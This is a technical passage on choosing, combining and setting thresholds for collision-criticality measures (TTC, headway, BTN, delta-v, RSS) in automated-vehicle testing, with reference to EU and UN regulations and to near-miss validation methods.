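| Rolling up to a stationary car | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.7 m/s² | 1.0 m/s |

The car rolling along at walking pace is the worst event by TTC, tailgating is the worst by headway, and the cut-in is the worst by required deceleration. The TTC ranking is clearly wrong, since light braking is enough and a failure to brake would only dent a bumper. Whether tailgating or the cut-in is worse depends on the tester's purpose. The cut-in requires immediate action, while tailgating requires none until the front car brakes. But if the front car then brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind takes a second to do the same, they collide with a speed difference of 6 m/s.

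TTC, headway and PET don't measure how severe a collision would be. Required deceleration includes the speed difference, but it measures how hard the collision is to avoid, not how much damage it would do. FHWA's report measures the two separately, using TTC, PET and deceleration for the severity of the conflict, and the vehicles' highest speed and greatest speed difference for the severity of a resulting collision. A junction with many slow conflicts may be less urgent than one with a few fast ones.

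The usual measure of collision severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during impact. For a vehicle of mass m₁ that hits one of mass m₂ and stays in contact with it,

delta-v = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × |v₁ − v₂|

Westhofen and colleagues also give a formula by Joksch for the approximate probability that a two-vehicle collision is fatal:

P ≈ (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴

If the cars in the cut-in are equally heavy and the automated car does not brake, delta-v is 5.6 m/s and the probability is about 0.1%. If a 1.5-tonne car runs into a 30-tonne lorry at the same speeds, its delta-v is 10.6 m/s and the probability is 1.2%, about thirteen times as high. The TTC, headway and required deceleration are the same in both cases. The formula is a rough guide because it leaves out the angle of impact, the build of the vehicles and who is inside.

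### From one scene to a whole scenario

TTC, headway, required deceleration and BTN are scene-level measures, meaning they apply to a single instant. PET is a scenario-level measure because it needs the whole sequence. Combining any scene-level measure's values over time produces a scenario-level measure, but a scenario-level measure cannot be converted into a scene-level one.

The simplest way to score a scenario is to take the measure's worst value. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios written by language models, uses the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) in the episode. This catches a brief emergency, but a single tracking error can determine the score for the whole scenario. A low percentile is less sensitive to such errors but may hide a real danger that lasted only a few frames.

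An alternative is to take the value when someone first brakes or swerves. For TTC, this is called time to accident. In the cut-in, the time to accident is 1.8 seconds if the automated car brakes immediately and 0.8 seconds if it waits a second. The measure is undefined if nobody reacts.

Two other forms record how long the TTC stays low. Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time for which it is at or below a limit τ. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below the limit it falls:

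TET = time during which TTC ≤ τ

TIT = ∫ (τ − TTC) dt, over the time during which TTC ≤ τ

Suppose, for illustration only, that the limit is 3 seconds. In the cut-in, the automated car immediately brakes at 6 m/s². In another event, a car is travelling at 18 km/h, 14 m from a stationary queue. It then slows gently, keeping its TTC at 2.8 seconds for 5 seconds.

| Event | Lowest TTC | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|
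| Cut-in | 1.8 s | 1.25 s | 1.2 s² |
| Approach to a queue | 2.8 s | 5 s | 1.0 s² |

TET scores the approach to the queue four times as high as the cut-in, because it treats a TTC just below the limit the same as one close to zero. TIT scores the cut-in slightly higher, but a long enough approach would still exceed it, so neither measure reliably ranks events of very different lengths.

Averages have the opposite problem, since routine driving lowers them. If the chance of insufficient braking is 18% for 2 seconds and zero otherwise, the CPI is 3.6% for a 10-second recording but 0.6% for a 60-second one. To compare scenarios fairly, the tester has to start and end them all by the same rule, for example from the moment the other car enters the lane until the two cars' speeds match.

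The choice of level also affects when the tester can know the result. TTC at the instant of the merge, like Ponn and colleagues' "challenging" label, is available before the test. The lowest TTC over the run also depends on how the automated car responds, so it is known only after the run.

Testers also have to decide which pairs of road users to apply the measure to. A common approach is to calculate it between the automated car and every other road user and take the worst result. This covers conflicts that directly involve the automated car but misses cases where a driver swerves to avoid the automated car and nearly hits someone else. Calculating the measure for every pair of road users covers such cases, though it also includes conflicts that the automated car had nothing to do with.

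### Match the measure to the task

Westhofen and colleagues do not recommend a single best measure. They propose a suitability analysis, in which experts compare what a task needs with what each measure offers:

1. List the properties that matter for the task and turn them into requirements.
2. Rank the requirements by importance.
3. Assess each available measure, together with its possible motion models, on these properties.
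4. Take the most important requirement and discard every measure that fails it.
5. Repeat with the next requirement until none are left. If no measure survives, relax the requirements, add more measures or accept that nothing suits the task.

The relevant properties include the type of road user and scenario, the data required, whether the measure works while the car is driving, and whether its output can be ranked. Two others are sensitivity, the share of critical situations that the measure flags, and specificity, the share of uncritical situations that it leaves alone. Westhofen (2026), in *Criticality Metrics*, an online catalogue, rates the measures on these properties:

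| Measure | Suitable scenarios | Usable while driving | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Predicted paths overlap for some time | Yes | Medium | High |
| Headway | Car-following | Yes | High | Low |
| PET | Any with a conflict area | No | Medium | High |
| WTTC | Predicted paths overlap for some time | Yes | Almost maximal | Low |

Different tasks call for different measures from the table. A test car that can store only part of what it records needs a highly sensitive measure, because a deleted critical scene cannot be recovered. WTTC is suitable for this, and an analyst can remove the false alarms later. A computer search for dangerous parameter values needs a graded measure, because one that gives 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. For pass or fail criteria, the tester needs a measure with a defensible threshold.

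Westhofen and colleagues test their method on an unprotected left turn, where an automated car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. They want to find the critical parameter values by fitting a statistical model to simulated runs. From the full set of 43 measures, they remove three that concern pedestrians or cyclists and two that give only a yes or no. They also remove a larger group, including headway, TTC, TET and TIT, whose measures suit only car-following or require a predicted collision. Others fail on validity, including WTTC, which does not distinguish harmless passing from a close encounter well enough. Fourteen measures remain, including PET, required deceleration, BTN and CPI.

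Some of these choices are debatable. Required deceleration is zero whenever the motion model predicts no collision, so it has the same problem at junctions as TTC, which they reject. Both required deceleration and BTN would be zero in the example of the two cars that miss by a tenth of a second. A tester who uses them for a left turn should at least add PET or its predictive version. The ratings also rest largely on expert judgement, and the reviewers report finding no published evidence for many measures. Tests against collisions and other data are needed to show whether a measure identifies dangerous situations.

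For the motorway cut-in, the tester needs measures that work for car-following and can be ranked. They should cover a fast approach, a short gap at equal speeds, the grip of the road and the damage from a collision. BTN covers the fast approach and the grip, headway covers the short gap, and delta-v covers the damage. TTC would add little, since the required deceleration in BTN already includes it, but it may be worth keeping if the recordings contain no data on grip. The cut-in then has a BTN of 0.5, a headway of 0.8 seconds and a delta-v of 5.6 m/s.

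### Combine several measures into one result

Three values are informative, but a search algorithm or a filter usually needs one. The tester first has to put the measures on a common scale, as a low TTC is bad and a low BTN is good. Zipfl and colleagues convert measures that fall as danger rises with

f(x) = e^(−αx)

which gives 1 for a value of zero and approaches 0 for large values. The coefficient α sets how quickly the score falls. With α = 1, a TTC of 1.8 seconds becomes 0.17 and a headway of 0.8 seconds becomes 0.45. A gap of 20 m would become practically zero, so distances need a much smaller α than times.

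A cautious tester can then take the worst score, so that a good value on one measure never cancels out a bad value on another. However, a single oversensitive measure can dominate the result. For instance, if the set includes WTTC, ordinary overtaking may be rated critical.

A weighted sum uses all the scores, but the ranking can depend on the weights. With equal weights for TTC and headway, tailgating scores 0.38 and the cut-in 0.31. If TTC gets 70% of the weight, the order reverses, with the cut-in at 0.25 and tailgating at 0.23. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, so the tester should check whether changing the weights changes which scenarios are selected.

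Zipfl and colleagues also plot the scores on the axes of a spider chart and use the enclosed area as an overall value. The chart clearly shows which aspect of a scene is critical, but the area depends on the order of the axes. For example, if two of four measures score 1 and the others score 0, the area is 0.5 when the high scores are on neighbouring axes and zero when they are on opposite ones.

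Yes-or-no results from several measures can be combined with AND or OR. For one set of labels, Gamerdinger and colleagues call an object critical only if three measures all flag it: TTC, a crash index that includes severity, and a test of whether the distance is shorter than a calculated safe distance. Requiring all three reduces false alarms but misses every critical object that any one of them misses. Tailgating at equal speeds would never qualify because its TTC is infinite. Requiring only one of the three would catch it but cause more false alarms.

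A learned score uses a model trained on examples to combine several factors. Gamerdinger and colleagues train several fairly simple models on an object's type, size, relative position, relative speed and visibility, so that one model can cover cars, cyclists and pedestrians in any scenario. If the training labels come from TTC and similar formulas, the model may learn to reproduce the formulas' mistakes.

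Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, limit how far the learned part can depart from physics. They first calculate how much time a car should have in hand:

safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + allowance for uncertainty

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, available braking of 6 m/s² and no allowance, the typical safety time for the cut-in is 2.4 seconds, longer than its TTC of 1.8 seconds. A neural network can adjust this safety time to the situation, but only within half to twice the calculated value, here 1.2 to 4.7 seconds. The network also estimates when a critical event will occur, and the two estimates are combined into a risk score. A second correction can shift that score, again within a fixed limit. The method uses the movements that actually followed, so it can rate completed drives but cannot warn a car in advance.

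To combine the risks R₁, …, Rₙ from all surrounding road users, Luo and colleagues use

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

The combined score would be the chance of at least one collision if the individual risks were independent probabilities. It rises with the number of road users, even if each is nearly harmless. Twenty vehicles with a score of 0.03 each give a combined score of 0.46, which is higher than the score for a single vehicle at 0.4. Luo and colleagues therefore compare drives only when the surrounding traffic is the same. The highest individual risk is a better measure for ranking a cut-in on an empty motorway against one in dense traffic.

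## Set and justify the threshold for road vehicles

Published thresholds for time to collision (TTC) range from about 1 to 3 seconds. For a car travelling at 90 km/h behind one merging at 50 km/h, these correspond to gaps of 11 m and 33 m. A merge at 20 m has a TTC of 1.8 seconds, so it is critical under a 3-second threshold but routine under a 1-second one. A tester who adopts a published value from this range therefore has to explain why it suits the speeds, the vehicle and the purpose of the test.

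Testers usually justify a threshold by calculating the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision, by asking whether a careful human driver would have avoided it, or by applying a formal rule for the distance a car should keep.

### Calculate the last moment for braking

Suppose the automated car is faster than the merging car by v. It covers a distance of vρ relative to that car before its brakes begin to act, where ρ is its reaction time. The braking then builds up evenly over a time τ until it reaches the full deceleration β. This costs almost exactly as much distance as full braking that starts τ/2 later. Losing the speed difference at full braking takes a further v²/(2β). The gap therefore has to be at least

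d = vρ + vτ/2 + v²/(2β)

and dividing by v gives the shortest TTC at which braking still prevents the collision:

TTC ≥ v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

An exact calculation would subtract another βτ²/(24v), but in the cut-in that is only two thousandths of a second.

The European Commission uses this limit for cut-ins in its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles. For ordinary vehicles it assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a build-up time of 0.3 seconds. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, it assumes only 2.4 m/s², with the same reaction time and a build-up time of 0.12 seconds. At a speed difference of 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the limits are

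ordinary vehicle: 11.1/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.18 s

standing passengers: 11.1/4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 2.47 s

The formula reproduces all twelve limits that the Commission lists:

| Speed difference | Ordinary vehicle | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 3.05 s |
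| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

Different assumptions about who is braking could account for much of the published range. When an automated car turns into or crosses a road, the Commission assumes that drivers with priority take 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². If such a driver is closing in at 40 km/h, the same formula gives a limit of 3.35 seconds. The speed difference is the same in all three calculations, but this limit is nearly three times the one for a computer-controlled car with good brakes.

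The table also shows why a fixed threshold is hard to defend. A limit of 1.5 seconds matches the formula for ordinary vehicles only at a speed difference of 54 km/h. Under that limit, the car would be excused at 20 km/h for collisions it could have avoided with plenty of time to spare. At 100 km/h, where the formula gives 2.56 seconds, it would be required to avoid collisions that braking can no longer prevent.

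### Apply the EU limit to the cut-in

The Commission measures the TTC when the merging vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, and the gaps below are measured at the same moment. An ordinary car must avoid the collision if the gap is at least 13.1 m, but a minibus with standing passengers must avoid it only if the gap is at least 27.5 m. The last two columns of the table give the speed at which each vehicle would hit the merging car if it braked exactly as the Commission assumes.

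| Gap | TTC | Ordinary car | Minibus, standing passengers | Impact speed, car | Impact speed, minibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.0 s | Must avoid | Must avoid | None | None |
| 20 m | 1.8 s | Must avoid | No duty to avoid | None | 22 km/h |
| 12 m | 1.08 s | No duty to avoid | No duty to avoid | 13 km/h | 31 km/h |

The car must still reduce the harm when a cut-in falls below the limit. The English text garbles the consequence of a later cut-in ("it can no longer be assumed that there will be no collision avoidance"), but the next sentence is clear. The car may switch from avoiding the collision to softening it only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. For a pedestrian or cyclist who emerges from behind an obstruction, the Commission requires a cut of at least 20 km/h in the impact speed. It sets no figure for cut-ins, although braking also helps a lot there,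 lowering the impact speed from 40 to 13 km/h at 12 m. By Joksch's formula, in which the risk of death rises with the fourth power of the speed change, that removes about 99% of the risk.

The minibus's limit depends on a judgement about passenger safety as well as on physics. For pedestrians and cyclists, the Commission assumes braking at 6 m/s² even with passengers standing. If the minibus braked that hard for the merging car, it would need a TTC of only 1.09 seconds and would easily avoid the collision at 20 m. Braking at the lower figure of 2.4 m/s² keeps the passengers from falling but results in a collision between two vehicles at 22 km/h. For pedestrians and cyclists, the falls are accepted because a pedestrian would fare much worse. This trade-off is reasonable, but the tester should record the 20 m cut-in as a collision that the minibus could avoid but has no duty to. The Commission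 also allows harder braking in an emergency, so the manufacturer may choose to have the minibus use it.

The formula leaves out several things that matter on the road, including grip. The Commission wants the cut-in limits met in any weather, whereas its rules for turning and crossing assume a dry road in proper condition. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², an ordinary car needs a TTC of at least 1.64 seconds to avoid a collision by braking at this speed difference. If the gap is 15 m, the TTC is 1.35 seconds, so the limits require the car to avoid a collision that braking alone cannot prevent. The manufacturer could have the car swerve, where there is room, or exclude such roads from the operational design domain (ODD).

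The derivation also assumes that the merging driver holds a steady speed, but the legal duty depends only on the TTC at the moment of the cut-in. Suppose the other car merges 20 m ahead and immediately brakes to a halt at 4 m/s². It stops after 24 m, so the automated car has 44 m to stop. At 25 m/s and with braking of 6 m/s², the automated car needs 58 m, yet the rule, read literally, still requires it to avoid the collision. A separate rule requires the car to cope with full braking by a vehicle ahead, but only if nobody has cut in. The tester should therefore fix the merging driver's later behaviour in the scenario and agree it with the approval authority, because the verdict may depend on it.

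A broader objection is that a limit based on braking covers only the last second. The automated car may have caused the problem by passing a slow queue 40 km/h faster than the queue was moving. If it had slowed to 70 km/h beforehand, the merge at 12 m would have had a TTC of 2.2 seconds, three times the limit for the lower speed difference. The Commission separately requires cars to drive with anticipation, but it sets no numerical threshold for this. A test that begins at the cut-in cannot check for anticipation, so the tester also has to simulate the approach.

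One advantage of the formula is that anyone can recalculate it, and an engineer who disagrees with the result can point to the assumption at fault. For instance, the reaction time of 0.1 seconds covers only the start of emergency braking, which is why it looks very short. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which gives the software time to detect and track it. Manufacturers can also use other parameters if they document their assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service, and demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

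### Compare the car with a careful driver

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a model of a competent and careful human driver. The model driver notices a cut-in when the other car has moved 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). A tester simulates this driver in the same scenario as the automated car. If the model driver avoids the collision, it is preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too.

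For a speed difference of 40 km/h, the model driver needs a TTC of about 2.2 seconds at the moment of noticing. That looks much more lenient towards the automated car than the EU limit of 1.18 seconds. But the clock starts earlier, before the other car has crossed the line. With a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, the merging car moves another 0.78 m sideways between being noticed and being 30 cm into the next lane. How much time this gives the driver depends on how briskly it merges:

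| Sideways speed | Shortest preventable TTC when 30 cm into the lane | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 7 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.4 s | 16 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.8 s | 20 m |

(These figures ignore the slightly harder braking that the model allows once the other car is directly ahead.)

The model driver therefore only just avoids a collision in the 20 m cut-in if the other car swings across quickly, but can avoid one at 10 m if the other car drifts over slowly. Under the EU formula, however, an ordinary car has no duty to avoid a collision in the slow 10 m merge, where the TTC is 0.9 seconds. The human model is the stricter standard below a sideways speed of about 0.8 m/s. A tester can combine the two by requiring the automated car to avoid a collision whenever either standard would require it.

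The international standard ISO 34502 makes this comparison part of a general principle that an automated car should cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful driver could have prevented it. The principle is appealing because most people would find it hard to accept a driverless car that hits something a good driver would have avoided, or to blame one for a collision that no driver could have prevented.

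Critics can object that nobody has defined this driver. Response times vary with age, alertness and the situation, and a population average includes people who are tired or looking at their phones. Adding half a second to the model driver's response time would raise every limit in the table by half a second, so some collisions would no longer count as preventable even though nothing on the road had changed. A defender can answer that the parameters are public and that a regulator can base them on attentive drivers. But choosing those parameters still requires agreement on who counts as careful, and driving habits differ between countries.

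It is also odd to excuse an automated car from a crash because a human would have reacted too slowly. A car that reacts in a tenth of a second has about a second more for braking than the model driver, and it never gets tired. The human standard works as a minimum for approving vehicles, since manufacturers are free to do better. During development, however, a tester who discards every scenario in which the model driver crashes would lose those in which the faster reaction could save lives.

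Human drivers can also be better than the model. A good driver notices a jammed exit lane, another driver's turned head or a turned front wheel, and eases off before the other car moves over. The model driver reacts only after the car has moved 0.375 m sideways. Regulation No. 157 now contains a second model, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which estimates how unsafe a situation is becoming and can brake gently before it becomes an emergency. This partly answers the objection, but the second model also relies on positions and speeds rather than cues such as a turned head.

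### Require a distance that is safe in the worst case

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes a different approach. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, published it in 2017. They wanted rules that a computer could follow and that would guarantee that an automated car never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. For two cars in the same lane, the rear car has to keep a distance of at least

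d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

where v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at b, which is a rate it can be relied on to reach. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

For the cut-in, the safe distance is 57 m, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² by the rear car and 8 m/s² by the front car. That is a headway of 2.3 seconds, slightly more than the two seconds many driving instructors teach. The driver who merges at 20 m has therefore left far too little room and is responsible for the danger. Under RSS, the automated car must still avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another.

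RSS also detects tailgating, which TTC misses. With the values above, a car following another at 130 km/h should stay 52 m back. The Commission's rule on full braking by a vehicle ahead works in a similar way, because a car can obey it only by leaving enough room beforehand. If both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the rear one has the Commission's delays for ordinary vehicles, 9 m is enough at 130 km/h, but the rear car needs 36 m if the front one brakes at 8 m/s².

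This sensitivity to the braking values is the main weakness of RSS as a threshold. With a response time of 1 second and braking of 4 m/s² by the rear car, the safe distance in the cut-in rises from 57 to 105 m. Even the merge at 100 m would then count as dangerous, although the automated car can handle it by slowing at 0.6 m/s². Supporters reply that a regulator can choose values to suit local roads and that the formula at least makes the choice visible. The standard IEEE 2846 helps by listing the kinds of assumption about other road users that such a model has to include, but it does not set their values.

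In dense traffic, other drivers will merge into a gap as large as 57 m, and the automated car has to drop back each time. A developer who shortens the distance to prevent this gives up part of the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the car measures positions and speeds correctly, so RSS cannot show that a car is safe when haze hides the vehicle ahead.

RSS assigns responsibility for collisions, but a fleet could have many collisions that are all the fault of other drivers, so RSS is a poor guide to which collisions a car should be able to prevent. It is more useful for deciding when a situation has stopped being routine, because its rules are based on whether the car could still avoid a collision if the driver ahead did something drastic.

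### Divide the scenarios into three zones

The EU limit separates the collisions an ordinary car has to avoid from those it doesn't have to, so the tester needs another threshold to separate routine driving from critical scenarios. A car 14 m behind the merging vehicle and one 100 m behind both have to avoid a collision, but only the one at 14 m needs emergency braking.

EU law distinguishes critical scenarios by emergency operation but does not specify the deceleration at which emergency operation begins. The table uses one option, the 2.4 m/s² that the Commission sets as the normal limit for standing passengers, because braking that lets passengers stay standing is hardly an emergency. With the reaction and build-up times of an ordinary car, the formula gives a threshold of 2.56 seconds, or 28.5 m. Using the 3 m/s² that the Commission allows a turning car to impose on drivers with priority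 would reduce the distance to 23 m, while using the RSS distance above would increase it to 57 m.

| Zone | Gap in the cut-in | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | More than 28.5 m | Smooth braking, traffic rules, no needless stops |
| Critical but preventable | 13.1 to 28.5 m | No collision |
| Not preventable under the rule | Less than 13.1 m | Lower impact speed, no second collision |

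The merges at 100, 20 and 12 m fall into different zones. The minibus with standing passengers has no middle zone, because 2.4 m/s² is both its normal braking limit and the braking that the Commission assumes in a cut-in emergency. Under this scheme, the minibus either can avoid a merging car by normal braking or has no duty to avoid it. A tester who wants a middle zone has to set the normal limit lower, for example at the braking that passengers find comfortable.

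The zones also depend on how fast the automated car is driving before the cut-in. At 70 km/h instead of 90 km/h, the boundary between the preventable and unpreventable zones moves from 13.1 m to 4 m. Testers should therefore use the car's actual arrival speed to assign each concrete scenario to a zone, and should be suspicious if many scenarios fall in the bottom row. A car that often arrives too fast for its brakes may need to drive more slowly, even if it brakes well in an emergency.

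Whether a collision is foreseeable is separate from whether it is preventable, and deciding it requires a cut-off for exposure. In the invented recordings, a car merges 10 m or less ahead, at least 40 km/h slower, once per 5,000 km, so a driver might meet this every few months. Such a merge is plainly foreseeable, but an ordinary car braking at 6 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. A collision with a sofa that falls off a lorry 100 m ahead may be preventable even though the test plan doesn't include it. The Commission requires cars to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in the ODD, and wants the test parameters to go beyond values already in databases. It doesn't say how rare an event has to be before a manufacturer may leave it out.

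### No time limit for automated parking

For automated valet parking, the European Commission dropped the TTC limit in March 2026. The parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or are already in the vehicle's path in the direction of driving. Its top speed may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a suitable maximum for the site. The Commission also allowed cars with such systems to be sold in unlimited numbers. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles had previously relied on a small-series scheme, which limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year.

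With the delays and braking that the cut-in rule assumes for an ordinary car, a car travelling at 10 km/h needs 1.3 m to stop, so it will hit a child who runs out 1 m ahead from between two parked cars. To stop within 1 m, it would have to drive at no more than about 8 km/h. A duty to avoid all collisions therefore mainly requires the car to choose a speed that suits its view, and the tests include moving objects that are hidden at first by an obstruction. On public roads, the Commission accepts that a car may hit a hidden pedestrian as long as it has cut its speed by 20 km/h.

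The parking rules set a threshold for object size. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in the car's path, behind bends and on ramps. The definition is circular because the test object depends on what the system can detect, so a system that overlooks small children could in principle be tested with a larger dummy. The approval authority can prevent this because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios. It should insist on a dummy the size of a small child wherever children may be present.

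### The new UN rules leave the choice open

The two global instruments that a UN forum approved in June 2026 contain the same basic duties in different legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The six-month objection period ends in late January 2027, and under the UN notice the regulation is to enter into force on the day it is adopted. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expects that to happen in January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

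Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that the forum expects each country to begin a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that cannot do so notifies the forum of the reason. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began a year-long consultation in July on its own voluntary guidance for automated driving.

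Both instruments put less weight on fixed tests than the EU's cut-in rule does. When the drafts came before the forum in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

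The general standard is a competent and careful human driver, but no particular model of that driver is compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the standard, which treats the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral comparison. A manufacturer may simulate a reference driver, compare behaviour in some other way or combine several approaches, and no single approach is presumed better. The manufacturer should explain its choice, allow for national differences and carefully select and interpret data on human drivers. Under this wording, a manufacturer could defend the model from Regulation No. 157, but could not assume that the authority will accept it.

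The drafters also tried to write guidance on criticality but could not agree. On 13 August 2026, the testing sub-group proposed deleting the relevant paragraph from the draft guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), members could not agree on any of several options, and the possible compromises added nothing worthwhile to guidelines that the forum had endorsed in 2024. The sub-group therefore referred manufacturers to those guidelines. The disagreement is not surprising, because the methods set very different thresholds for the same cut-in.

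According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed further gaps in Regulation No. 185 on 30 September. It identified requirements with no matching assessment provisions and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, and asked whether the forum should align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The working party has also set up a task force on sharing scenario information, and a workshop on applying the new rules first met on 15 October. The mandate for the next phase, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. That phase could produce a common threshold, although no one has committed to setting one.

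The guidance on vehicles already in use does include thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 draft that defines which "critical occurrences" manufacturers have to report. Those thresholds are meant for reporting to the authority, so a manufacturer should not use them to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions. But if its testing threshold is much looser than the reporting threshold, it may have to report events in service that it had treated as routine before approval.

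Until the authorities agree on more, the manufacturer has to justify its own threshold. For the cut-in, it should write down the exact formula, the moment at which it measures the gap, the values it assumes and the evidence for each. It should then vary these values to see whether the classification changes. Lowering the deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s² raises the limit for an ordinary car from 13.1 to 15.1 m, and raising the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds instead raises it to 17.5 m. The 20 m cut-in remains preventable in both cases, so its classification is fairly robust. A cut-in at 14 m becomes unpreventable with either change, and the manufacturer should test it as a preventable collision unless it has good evidence for the less demanding values.

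## Check whether the measure picks out real danger

A carefully derived threshold is of little use if the measure flags the wrong scenarios. To calculate the measure's sensitivity (the share of critical scenarios it flags) and specificity (the share of uncritical scenarios it does not flag), the tester has to determine which scenarios were critical without using the measure. The tester can use crash records, expert reviews of recordings, or a calculation of whether the car could still have avoided a collision.

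### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Crashes are the most direct evidence of danger, but a single junction may have only one or two a year. Near misses, which Hayward wanted to detect with time to collision (TTC), are far more common. Researchers at Lund in Sweden turned this idea into a routine method called the Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique. Hydén's *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation* (1987) describes it.

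Lund University defines a traffic conflict as an event in which the road users avoid a collision but lose a reasonable safety margin. Observers grade its severity by TTC and speed. According to *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, severity refers to the instant before the evasive action, when neither skill nor luck has affected the outcome. The lowest TTC usually comes after that instant. *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving* (Wang, Popp and Winner, 2022) shows that when a car closing on a steadily moving vehicle reaches its lowest TTC, it is already braking twice as hard as it needs to, so the greatest danger has already passed.

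To find out whether conflicts predict crashes, Swedish researchers collected data on both for 50 intersections in Malmö. According to *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents*, the type of road user and the average speed had by far the most influence on the relation between conflicts and crashes. A tester therefore can't apply the number of crashes per conflict at a slow junction to a motorway.

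Lund University reports a strong correlation between serious conflicts and crashes in large datasets. But busy junctions have more of both, so the two could correlate even if conflicts added no information beyond the amount of traffic. A harder test is whether conflicts predict crashes better than traffic counts do. According to a review Kraay compiled for SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, they were expected to do so in a number of countries.

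### Extrapolate from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory estimates how often crashes happen without using any crash records. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate floods higher than any they have measured. An analyst keeps only the conflicts whose lowest TTC falls below some limit s, then fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below s they fall. A crash is a conflict whose TTC reaches zero, so its probability is

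P(crash, given TTC < s) = (1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. Multiplying by the number of such conflicts per year gives the number of crashes per year.

If s is 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.5 seconds and ξ is −0.2, about 1% of conflicts end in a crash, so a junction with 300 conflicts a year should have about three crashes a year. If ξ is −0.3, the prediction drops to one crash in seven years, and at −1/3 or below the formula gives a crash probability of zero. A few hundred conflicts are often too few to tell these values of ξ apart. Tracking errors also matter more than usual because the method relies on the most extreme values. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) warn in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a roadside system can do well on detection benchmarks and still produce paths too unstable for identifying conflicts.

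Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, tested a related version of the method in a driving simulator. A hundred volunteers overtook slower vehicles on two-lane rural roads, completing 1,287 manoeuvres. There were nine head-on and two rear-end collisions, which the researchers left out when fitting the curves. Converted into numbers of crashes, their results are:

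| Collision | Close calls and crashes | Predicted crashes | Observed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on (TTC below 1.5 s) | 472 | 9.2 | 9 |
| Rear-end (headway below 2 s) | 494 | 1.6 | 2 |

The match is impressive but partly lucky. With nine observed head-on crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15, so a much worse prediction would also have fit the data. The researchers chose the headway limit and a rescaling of the data after comparing how well different options predicted the crashes, so the rear-end result is not an independent test.

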